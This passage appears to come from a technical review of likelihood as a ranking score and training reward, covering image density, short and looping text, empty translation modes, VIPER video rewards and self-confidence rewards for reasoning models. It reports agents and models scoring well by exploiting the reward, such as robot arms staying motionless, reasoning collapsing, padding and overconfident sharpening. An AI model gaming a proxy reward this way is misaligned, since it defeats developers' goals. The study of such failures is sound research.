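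Jazbec and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by computing their own uncertainty measure from pixels instead of CLIP features. The measure then became overly sensitive to the background, as BayesDiff was. Nothing else had changed, so using pixels seems to cause part of the problem. Their measure also lowered FID from 9.46 to 7.89 on a second diffusion model, UViT. However, it is not the likelihood of a picture under a model of exemplars. Realism is closer to likelihood ranking, because it is higher for pictures that resemble real images. Selecting the most realistic pictures raised precision on ADM by nine points but lowered recall by more than four, so the selected pictures were somewhat less varied.

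A feature density requires a pretrained network that responds to what the user cares about, and Jazbec and colleagues note that their reliance on CLIP limits their method to natural images. It also still depends on the choice of coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh's theorems show. Optimisation can exploit it too. When Sehwag and colleagues steered a diffusion model strongly towards rare feature values, hoping for unusual but realistic pictures, it produced poor ones. They had to add a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, to keep the pictures realistic. Likelihood ranking pushes towards high density rather than low, but in both cases the generator can score well without producing the kind of picture the developer wanted.

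## Text experiments: likelihood favours short and repetitive output

Each token added to a text has a probability below one, so it lowers the total log-likelihood, much as added detail does in an image.

Suppose a 10-token answer has an average log-likelihood of −3 per token and a 40-token answer has an average of −2. The totals are −30 and −80, so the short answer is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely and ranks first, even though its tokens are harder to predict on average. Length normalisation ranks answers by their averages instead, which reverses the order.

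### A model of long sentences that ranks short ones first

Dumoulin and colleagues measured this effect on the One Billion Words Benchmark, a large collection of English sentences. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 tokens, one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and one on sentences of any length below 50 tokens. They generated sentences with the third model and used each model's likelihoods to simulate a rater who follows the Luce choice rule. The table shows how often the simulated rater chose a sentence of at most 20 tokens over one of at least 30.

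| Training sentences | Short chosen, total log-likelihood | Short chosen, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | 100% | 100% |
| All lengths | 99.3% | 36.2% |
| Long only | 97.3% | 5.3% |

Under the plain rule, the model of long sentences picks the short one 97% of the time, although it almost never generates short sentences. This is possible because the probability of generating a long sentence is spread over far more possible sentences. Suppose a model writes a short sentence once in a million tries, and there are 10²⁰ plausible short sentences and 10⁶⁰ plausible long ones, all equally likely within their group. Each short sentence then has a probability of 10⁻²⁶, and each long one about 10⁻⁶⁰.

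Dumoulin and colleagues consider this an unrealistic account of human raters, who have no reason to prefer a short sentence just because fewer short sentences exist. They cite evidence that real raters slightly prefer longer responses.

Length normalisation fixes the ranking for the model of long sentences, but it introduces a bias in the model of all lengths, which now favours the long sentence 64% of the time (middle row). A strict ranking would probably be more one-sided, because the Luce rule turns small differences in average log-likelihood into nearly even choices.

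One cause is that later tokens are easier to predict, since the model has more context by then. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. If the log-probability averaged −1 over the first 20 tokens and then rose at this rate, a 40-token response would average −0.93 and an 80-token response −0.66, even if the two were equally good. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same upward trend in longer reasoning responses.

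Length-normalised likelihood also favours predictable phrases. After "The Lord of the", the word "Rings" has a probability close to 1, so it raises the average log-likelihood per token. *LBR* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend products by generating their titles, found that total log-likelihood favoured short titles and that normalisation could tilt the recommendations towards long ones, which often contain more of these predictable tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in text classification, where unnormalised scores produced short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often, while normalised scores favoured common phrases whether or not they suited the text.

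### When the most likely translation is empty

If short outputs score so well, the most likely output might be empty. This seldom shows up in translation systems because they use beam search, which builds a translation one token at a time and keeps only the k most likely partial translations, so it can easily miss the most likely complete one.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the true mode for each of 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's log-likelihood, so their program abandoned any partial translation whose log-likelihood had already fallen below that of the best complete one found so far. This ruled out enough possibilities to make exact search feasible. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many word sequences a translation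 shares with a human one.

| Search method | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable token at each step) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The system translated well only because its search usually failed to find the mode, the translation the model considers most likely. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always an empty translation. A much stronger translation model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences.

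In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, a translation model was given a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. It assigned the empty output a log-likelihood of −7.91, while its best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60. The model would therefore produce an empty output about once in 2,700 samples and this exact translation about once in 15,000.

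Stahlberg and Byrne tried to fix this by requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, but many of the results were still much too short. Length normalisation worked better. On about half of the test sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Making each translation the same length as the human one gave 37.9, but in real use that length isn't known in advance.

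### Loops

Translation leaves limited room for variety, because the source sentence determines most of the content. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied a more open task. They had GPT-2 Large, an early language model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

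Greedy decoding produced repetitive endings in 73.7% of 5,000 passages and beam search with k = 16 in 28.9%, compared with 0.3% for human text. Human text averaged a log-likelihood of about −2.5 per token, while the greedy and beam-search passages averaged about −0.4. Beam search repeated itself less often partly because its passages were shorter. In one example, beam search with k = 64 or more stopped immediately and produced an empty output.

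Repetitive loops get a high likelihood because the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones.

Length normalisation strengthens the preference for repetition. Suppose a 20-token passage has an average log-likelihood of −2.5 per token, for a total of −50. If the model then repeats the passage four times, with each copied token scoring −0.05, the total falls to −54 but the average rises to −0.54. Normalised ranking would therefore put the repetitive version above the original passage. The repetitive version would also have a higher total log-likelihood than 100 tokens of new text averaging −2.5, which would total −250.

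Ordinary sampling rarely looped, but its text was often incoherent and its log-likelihood was too low, averaging −3.1 per token. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the text averaged −2.6 per token and looped in 0.4% of passages, close to human text on both measures. Good text therefore had a moderate likelihood under GPT-2 rather than the highest possible.

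Researchers disagree about why likelihood favours short and repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing regularly includes words that are hard to predict, and larger models would not change that. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, describes another explanation: even the most likely texts have such tiny probabilities that small estimation errors determine which one ranks first. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a few bad training examples can cause the problem, even for a perfect model. If they are right, the most likely text should be good once the bad outputs are excluded.

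### Excluding bad outputs before ranking

Yoshida and colleagues first used exact search to see which bad outputs occur in larger models. They gave 1,000 prompts to LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two existing versions of it tuned to follow instructions. The most likely output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. For the prompts where Guanaco's most likely output was empty, the probability of an empty answer was typically only about one in 400,000, but every non-empty answer was even less likely.

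Some modes were bad without being empty. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Modes were worse for open-ended prompts, as one would expect if probability is split among many good answers.

Length normalisation cannot remove all of these outputs. Suppose a translation model copies its input with a probability of one in a billion, or a log-likelihood of −20.7. A good 30-token translation that averages −1 per token totals −30, so the copy scores higher. If the copy is also 30 tokens long, it averages −0.69 per token and still scores higher after normalisation.

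Their alternative is to search for the most likely output that has some property a, such as a suitable length or not being a copy. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | a) = log p(x) + log P(a | x) − log P(a)

The last term is the same for every output. If a finished output either has the property or doesn't, the middle term is zero when it does and minus infinity otherwise. Conditioning then discards the unsuitable outputs and ranks the rest by likelihood as before. A developer who ranks finished candidates could do the same with simple checks for length, copying and loops, if someone has anticipated those failures.

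Exact search confirmed the idea for short translations. On one set of sentences, the overall modes scored 27.7 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, while the best 12-token outputs scored 47.9. The search was too slow for longer outputs, so the researchers adapted beam search. At each step they ranked partial outputs by

log p(x₁, …, xₜ) + log P(a | x₁, …, xₜ)

A small classifier estimated the second term, the chance that the finished output will have the property. In translation, the property was having the same length as the human version. The baseline was ordinary beam search with k = 5, which was forced to stop at that length and often broke off mid-sentence. Search guided by the classifier found the more likely translation for 62.5% of sentences, against 26.4% for the baseline. It also raised BLEURT from 59.9 to 63.9, though BLEU hardly changed. In this test, better search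 found text that was more likely and, by one of the two measures, of higher quality.

Yoshida and colleagues also tried the method on the original LLaMA-7B, using a classifier that predicted whether an answer would be non-empty and pass a quality threshold. Human raters preferred the guided answers for 55.0% of 248 prompts and ordinary beam search for 30.5%. This is weaker evidence for likelihood because a learned reward model set the quality threshold and rejected 82.4% of the classifier's training examples. The classifier therefore selected for general quality as well as excluding broken outputs, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who uses likelihood to avoid collecting preference labels would also gain little from this filter, because it depends on those labels.

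### Short outputs in current models

Instruction tuning seems to make the old failures rarer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, and finds that tuning usually divides it by two to five. Halving the choices at each of 100 tokens would make a typical answer about 10³⁰ times as probable, so a rare empty answer would be much less likely to outscore it. This could explain why Alpaca and Guanaco had fewer empty modes than LLaMA. The paper itself uses the lower branching factor to explain why tuned models are less sensitive to the choice of decoding method.

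In translation, searching for high-likelihood output still works when the search is weak. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that production systems usually use beams of 4 to 10 and that larger beams often reduce quality. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), beam search with a beam of 5 gave better translations than sampling from large language models. However, in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), beam search with a 7-billion-parameter translation model did worse than best-of-10 sampling. After training made the model's likelihoods follow estimates of quality, beam search performed about as well as best-of-100 sampling.

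For reasoning tasks, researchers have tried sampling from p^α, with α above 1, which makes likely responses more common. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that this differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a first token A has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while B has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares 0.4 and 0.6 and normalises the results, so it picks A 31% of the time. Sampling from p^α squares the probabilities of whole sequences, which gives 0.16 for A and a total of 0.036 for B's ten sequences, so it picks A 82% of the time. The paper argues that this helps with reasoning because it favours tokens that lead to a few very likely solutions. The same effect can favour ending the response immediately, because the end-of-response token also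 has only one continuation.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to match p⁴ closely, and it collapsed into answers too short to be useful. The instruction-tuned version kept a reasonable length, which they attribute to its chat training. Approximate sampling methods avoided the collapse because they never got close to p⁴, just as beam search had avoided empty translations.

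The same paper also tested best-of-n selection with each model's own log-likelihood, using 500 competition mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | One low-temperature sample | Highest total | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 63.1 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 75.4 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini instruct | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

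Length normalisation made a clear difference only for the base model. On graduate-level science questions, the two rules gave almost identical results, and neither differed from a single sample by more than 1.4 points.

### Loops and wrong answers in current models

Newer models also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all of them looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while the larger model that had supplied its training examples hardly looped. Smaller models generally looped more than larger ones from the same family, and harder problems usually caused more loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) gives the same explanation as Holtzman and colleagues, that each repetition makes the next more probable, and adds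 that greedy decoding cannot escape a loop once it begins.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found broken text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of all outputs. The rate varied between model families and was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

Even when neither of two answers is obviously broken, the more likely one may not be better. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the probability of whole responses with their correctness for eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, using models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Across different questions in one benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero. Only the mathematics benchmark had a positive average.

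A plausible reason for the contrast is that easy questions tend to produce answers that are both probable and correct, while hard questions tend to produce answers that are neither. Likelihood would then help identify questions the model can answer, but not choose between two answers to the same question, as likelihood ranking must. The correlation did tend to be higher for questions the model usually got right.

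The test conditions made it hard for likelihood to identify correct answers. All 32 answers came from low-temperature sampling, which had already removed most of the improbable ones, and differences in length could also have obscured a relationship between likelihood and correctness. The models scored their own answers, so the result may not apply to a separate scoring model trained on correct solutions. Still, weighting answers by probability usually did worse than a simple majority vote.

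## Training experiments with likelihood as the reward

Ranking tests use existing outputs, but during training a learner can drift towards outputs that no test contained. Most training experiments either use a video model to score agents in games and robot simulations or train language models to reason.

### VIPER: expert videos in place of a task reward

Escontrela and colleagues call their method VIPER, short for Video Prediction Rewards. After each action the agent receives

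rₜ = log p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ) + β eₜ

Here xₜ is the video frame at step t, p is the frozen video model, k is the number of earlier frames the model is conditioned on, eₜ is an exploration bonus and β is its weight. Escontrela and colleagues used existing novelty rewards as the bonus, in place of the entropy term in the KL formula. One such method trains several networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differ. These bonuses shrink as situations become familiar, but entropy does not, so the best agent is no longer strictly guaranteed to match the experts exactly.

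The VIPER experiments covered 28 tasks. Fifteen came from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies run, balance or swing. Seven were Atari games, and six were robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark. For each Control and Atari task, the expert videos were the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes from agents that had learned the task from its true reward. A motion-planning program supplied 100 demonstrations of each robot task.

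The two baselines were a "task oracle", which was an agent trained on the true task reward, and Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an imitation method. In AMP, a second network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

On the control tasks, VIPER came close to expert performance and finished slightly below the oracle, which also had access to the simulator's internal state, while VIPER received only pixels. VIPER approached the oracle on Atari and beat it on RLBench, where the true reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions and so gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. VIPER also beat AMP, whose runs on the control tasks the researchers stopped early because of poor performance. AMP did much worse when it had videos of all the tasks instead of one, possibly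 because its second network learned to reject everything the agent did.

These are good results for a pure likelihood reward, but most of the expert videos came from agents already trained with the true reward in the same simulator. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that such footage is not readily available in the real world. In one experiment, they trained a video model on two different robot arms, one doing 23 tasks and the other 30, with 20 tasks in common. The model then supplied a useful reward for a combination of arm and task that was not in its training data.

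### Standing still, and other ways to be predictable

When the researchers set β to zero on the control tasks, leaving only log-likelihood in the reward, the agent's behaviour collapsed. The mathematics predicts this, but the researchers also give a second possible cause. An agent with a dense reward and no reason to explore can settle early on a mediocre strategy.

With video at the full frame rate, the model gave high likelihood to recordings in which nothing moved, and the trained robot arms seldom moved or touched anything. The demonstrations start slowly and the simulator runs fast, so adjacent frames are nearly identical.

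A rough calculation shows how strongly this reward can favor staying still. The model encodes each RLBench frame as 256 discrete codes. Suppose it gives every code in an unchanged region a probability of 0.99, and that a small arm movement changes 10 codes, each of which it predicts with probability 0.3. A still frame then has a log-likelihood of −2.6 and a frame with movement has −14.5, so the arm gets about 12 more reward per step by doing nothing. The repair that worked was to give the model only every fourth frame. The expert's arm visibly moves between these frames, so the model predicts that those 10 codes will change. If it now gives "unchanged" a probability of 0.05 at each of them, the still frame's log-likelihood drops to −32.4, and moving gets the higher reward.

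Agents also often froze in one pose when the researchers replaced the video model with a network that makes a single deterministic prediction. The researchers expect a model that doesn't condition on earlier frames to reward standing still on many tasks, because it could only measure whether each frame resembles a common one. Even with a well-chosen frame rate, if the world or the demonstrator is unpredictable, an agent can raise its reward by going wherever the video model is least uncertain, whether or not that helps with the task. Image models show a similar bias when they assign a higher likelihood to a blank wall than to gravel.

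In the game Pong, the scoreboard disrupted the reward even though it was irrelevant to play. The expert videos showed only games in which the opponent had not scored. Once the opponent scored against the learning agent, the scoreboard no longer matched any in the training videos, the reward became noisy and the agent played more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard when training the video model made the agents steadier. When the compressed code for each frame was too small, it also left out important details, such as the ball in Breakout.

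### Video rewards since VIPER

In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) tested VIPER's reward on agents whose bodies looked different from the expert's. VIPER did reasonably well when only the colour changed, from orange to gray, but its performance collapsed when the body became thicker. Their own method, XIPER, translates each of the agent's frames into the expert's visual style and then scores the translation with a VIPER-style model. It beat VIPER and two adversarial methods on most tasks.

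XIPER depends on the quality of its translator. A modest loss of translation quality caused complete failure on a pole-balancing task, although XIPER still worked on some running tasks. Yang and colleagues also scored recordings of a real robot arm using only expert videos from simulation. The scores rose and fell with the true reward, but the researchers did not use them to train a robot.

Their results also complicate the finding about exploration. Setting the bonus weight β to zero improved performance on some tasks but badly damaged it on others, such as making a simulated cheetah run. A weight of one gave the most consistent results across the three tasks tested. The bonus therefore seems to protect against collapse, though some tasks do not need that protection.

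The least favourable evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They trained agents on 12 robot tasks from MetaWorld and 4 from ManiSkill, giving every agent the task's own success signal and adding different learned rewards. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded at the end of training.

| Reward added to the success signal | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
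|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

Diffusion Reward gives the agent a reward when a video diffusion model's predictions of what comes next have low uncertainty. ReWiND (a 2025 robotics method, unrelated to the text method REWIND) learns to estimate how much of the task is complete. Li and colleagues developed DiTaR.

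Adding VIPER's likelihood made agents worse than giving them no learned reward at all. Li and colleagues argue that an absolute likelihood measures how ordinary a moment looks under the expert videos, which doesn't tell the agent whether it is getting anywhere. DiTaR pays for change instead. It predicts a compact description of the current scene from the preceding frames and the instruction, measures the squared error eₜ of that prediction, and sets the reward to

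rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋Δ)

where Δ is a short interval. An agent that holds a pose with a steady error of 0.1 earns nothing, because the two terms are equal. An agent whose error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 earns 0.30. Over an episode nearly all the terms cancel, leaving the difference between the end and the beginning, so there is no income from sitting in a likely state.

DiTaR's large lead can't be attributed to that change of formula alone. Its model was trained on several big collections of robot video, whereas VIPER's was trained only on expert videos of the test tasks. DiTaR also filters out camera shifts, lighting and other irrelevant variation. The comparison between VIPER and no added reward is cleaner, since both used the same learning algorithm and exploration set-up, but its result conflicts with VIPER's success on RLBench. The two studies used different tasks, algorithms and reward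 weights, and neither shows which difference matters.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) also moves away from raw likelihood. Its generative model predicts what a successful change in the scene would look like, and the reward measures how well the agent's movement matches that prediction. Recent researchers still learn rewards from videos of success, but have become less willing to use the video model's likelihood directly.

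### Rewarding the reasoning that leads to a reference answer

A language model can learn to reason by trial and error if its final answers can be checked. This works for arithmetic and code but not for most of chemistry, law or history, where a correct answer can take many forms. Several groups have therefore used a likelihood as the reward instead.

The model reads a question and writes out some reasoning. The trainer then adds a reference answer from the dataset, in place of the model's own, and calculates the probability the model assigns to it after that reasoning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces the reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. All attempts at a question use the same reference answer, so the likelihood ranks the reasoning rather than the answer.

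This arrangement avoids many of the problems that likelihood rewards have elsewhere. Every attempt is scored on the same string of tokens, so a model cannot raise its score by giving a short or repetitive answer. A similar but weaker condition helps likelihood rank protein mutants, which share all but a few of their residues. However, the scorer is usually the model being trained rather than a frozen one, so the score can also rise simply because the model is learning the answer.

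Suppose the reference has L tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_L after a particular piece of reasoning. Three rewards are in use:

- sequence probability: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L
- mean token probability: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) / L
- log-probability: log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

The first is VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The second is the core of *RLPR*, by Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025). Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared all three and favoured the third.

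Sequence probability and log-probability always rank the attempts at a question in the same order, since a logarithm preserves order. The mean token probability can give a different ranking. For example, one attempt might give the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, while another gives them 0.5 each. The first has the higher mean (0.60 against 0.50), but the second makes the whole answer about 15 times as likely. Yu and colleagues consider the mean's tolerance of a single low probability an advantage, because that low probability may only mean that the model would have chosen a synonym. The tolerance is a disadvantage when the improbable token is a digit that determines whether the answer is correct.

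### Why sequence probability fails on long answers

One reward can train a model while another that ranks every attempt identically cannot, because these training methods use the size of the gaps between rewards. VeriFree, for instance, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same question, and the difference determines how strongly training reinforces the reasoning in that attempt.

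Take a reference of 100 tokens. After poor reasoning the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and after better reasoning 0.6.

| Reward | Poor reasoning | Better reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 × 10⁻²³ | 7 × 10⁻²³ |
| Mean token probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | −69.3 | −51.1 | 18.2 |

The better reasoning makes the answer 80 million times as likely, but when the reward is sequence probability, the difference in reward is far too small to change the model. With a five-token answer, the two probabilities would be 0.03 and 0.08, which are far enough apart to train on. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so training on p is the same as training on log p with every step multiplied by p. When p is close to zero, the model hardly changes. This also happens with a short answer if the model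 initially gives it a probability close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. For answers this short, using sequence probability as the reward has a simple justification. Suppose only one wording is correct, and some reasoning leads the model to write it 30% of the time. A checker that samples one answer gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, and Zhou and colleagues proved that VeriFree's training signal is never noisier than the checker's.

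### What the three rewards achieved

VeriFree matched training in which a second language model, trained for the purpose, checked the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with the checker. At 4 billion parameters, the scores were 63.5% with VeriFree and 63.0% with the checker, and at 1.7 billion they were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree's reward requires the exact wording of the reference answer, but adding other correct wordings to a mathematics training set improved results only slightly.

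RLPR starts from the mean token probability and adds two steps. It subtracts the score the same reference answer gets without reasoning, so that answers the model already knew get little reward, and it skips questions on which all attempts score about the same. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions outside mathematics and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. The model scored 40.9 before this training and 53.6 after it, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based checker, 52.0 for a method with a trained checking model, and 49.4 for VeriFree in their own rerun. Removing either step lowered the score by between one and three points on the two benchmarks used for this test.

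Replacing the mean with sequence likelihood, while keeping everything else the same, lowered accuracy from 55.4 to 33.5 on one of those benchmarks and from 56.5 to 34.2 on the other. Both results are below the untrained model's scores (41.4 and 37.6). VeriFree scored 47.6 and 49.0 on the same two benchmarks, so much of its performance seems to depend on its limit on answer length.

Yu and colleagues also had human annotators mark eight responses to each of 100 questions as correct or incorrect, then measured how often each method ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. On general questions, the rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and the trained checking model 69%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards, reports about 90% for RLPR's probability score. Zenn and Geiping, by contrast, found that a model's likelihood for its own answers barely distinguished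 correct from incorrect answers to the same question. This difference is expected because RLPR's score uses the correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* adds that rewards like RLPR's still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that the same method gets different results in different papers because the papers grade final answers differently.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards under the same conditions on two models of about 3 billion parameters each. They used short-answer mathematics problems as well as long proofs, which no simple checker can grade. For the proofs they measured perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-likelihood per token and falls as the reference becomes easier to predict. A perplexity of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct.

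| Training | Maths, most probable tokens (% correct) | Maths, random sampling (% correct) | Maths perplexity | Proof perplexity | Reasoning tokens before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 | – | – |
| Sequence probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
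| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
| Imitating references, no reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

With short answers, all the rewards did equally well when the model wrote its most probable token at each step, but the model trained with the log-probability reward did much worse under random sampling. This reward penalises confident mistakes severely, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Random sampling then sometimes picks a wrong one. This probably explains why earlier researchers had found log-probability rewards disappointing.

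Zhou and colleagues had offered a different explanation. Log-probability training includes a term that trains the model to produce the reference answer, and this term has full weight whether the preceding reasoning is good or bad. If the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples and the reference is six, the model is still trained to write "six". VeriFree gives the term little weight in such cases, because the reference is improbable after that reasoning. The argument is plausible, but any harm did not show up in the accuracy of the most probable answers.

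On proofs, the model learned nothing from the sequence-probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other two rewards lowered perplexity, but they did so by making the model stop reasoning. Its reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 10 or fewer, including formatting, and its perplexity ended up equal to that of a model trained only to imitate the reference proofs. The gain therefore came from imitation, and ranking the reasoning added nothing measurable. Nobody judged whether the models' proofs had improved.

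Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this shrinkage to the untrained model, in which longer reasoning tended to accompany a lower log-probability for the reference. Penalizing short reasoning or strengthening the KL penalty kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. They note that an earlier group eventually beat imitation on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers given much more training, though there is little evidence for this.

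### Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers

Collecting reference answers takes effort, so some researchers have tried to do without them by rewarding the model for confidence in its own output. The reward is the likelihood the model assigns to that output, or a closely related measure. Nothing outside the model fixes the text being scored or the model scoring it.

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It is trained in rounds with its own log-likelihood as the reward, and a KL penalty with β = 1 keeps it near its state at the start of each round. The earlier solution, q(x) p(x)^{1/β}, becomes q(x)^2 because p equals q here, so a full round squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.46 after one round and 0.99 after five, whether or not the answer is correct.

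*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for majority voting, in which the model writes several answers and the most common one counts as correct. If the leading answer never changes and each update increases its share, its probability approaches one. The paper calls this sharpening because it strengthens what the model already tends to say.

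Sharpening helps at first if the model's most probable answers are usually right. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and early on, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers. Later, the model's answers kept becoming more consistent while its accuracy on three mathematics contests fell. They tuned four settings for each of five such rewards, and nearly every version eventually declined. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

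The rewards failed in different ways. Training on the total probability of the response made responses shorter and shorter, while training on the average log-likelihood per token made the model pad its responses with repeated text. The same two biases appear when likelihood is used to rank finished text. Normalising for length therefore replaced one collapse with the other. Majority voting and a third measure of confidence led to a slower decline.

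He et al. also trained the model on single problems to see whether it was correcting itself. In 22 of 25 cases, it only became more confident in the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Changes in the other three depended on whether its most confident attempt was usually correct. Training on six problems where the most confident attempt was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The training made it more likely to settle on the answer it already favoured, even on other problems, and that answer was correct for those two.

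### What kept training stable

An outside standard makes the clearest difference. He et al. ran the same model on the same problems with the true answers and did not see this collapse. VIPER's agents also had an outside standard, a frozen model of expert videos, but some learned to stay motionless anyway. The agents could choose what the model would score. A reference answer removes that choice, which probably explains why rewards based on reference answers have produced the steadiest gains, provided that the reference is not extremely improbable at the start.

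Without a reference answer, the stability of training depends heavily on the number of problems. He et al. trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems stayed stable even when the researchers deliberately picked ones on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and accuracy on two contests still improved. With so few problems, the model seems to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, it had moved about half as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as it did with 512 problems. This makes confidence rewards better suited to a brief adjustment on the questions at hand than to long training.

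*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces the threshold in a simplified model that can be solved mathematically. In runs that collapse, the self-assessed reward climbs to 0.999 while accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The probability of collapse rises from zero to one as the training set grows three- or fourfold, and changing only the learner's initial confidence moves the critical size from 189 to 8,740. The paper's remedy is an entropy bonus on the average of the learner's choices over all problems. This bonus allows the learner to be certain about each problem but discourages it from drifting towards the same choice on all of them.

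The starting model also matters. In a Qwen model that had already learned from worked reasoning, the self-assigned rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout, while in the corresponding base model their accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, so He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which model is worth training.

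Another option is to have the model check its work rather than to measure its confidence. In puzzles that require reaching a target number by arithmetic, solutions are hard to find but easy to check. He et al. asked the model to judge its own solutions to such puzzles, and accuracy kept improving after a temporary dip in the quality of its judgments.

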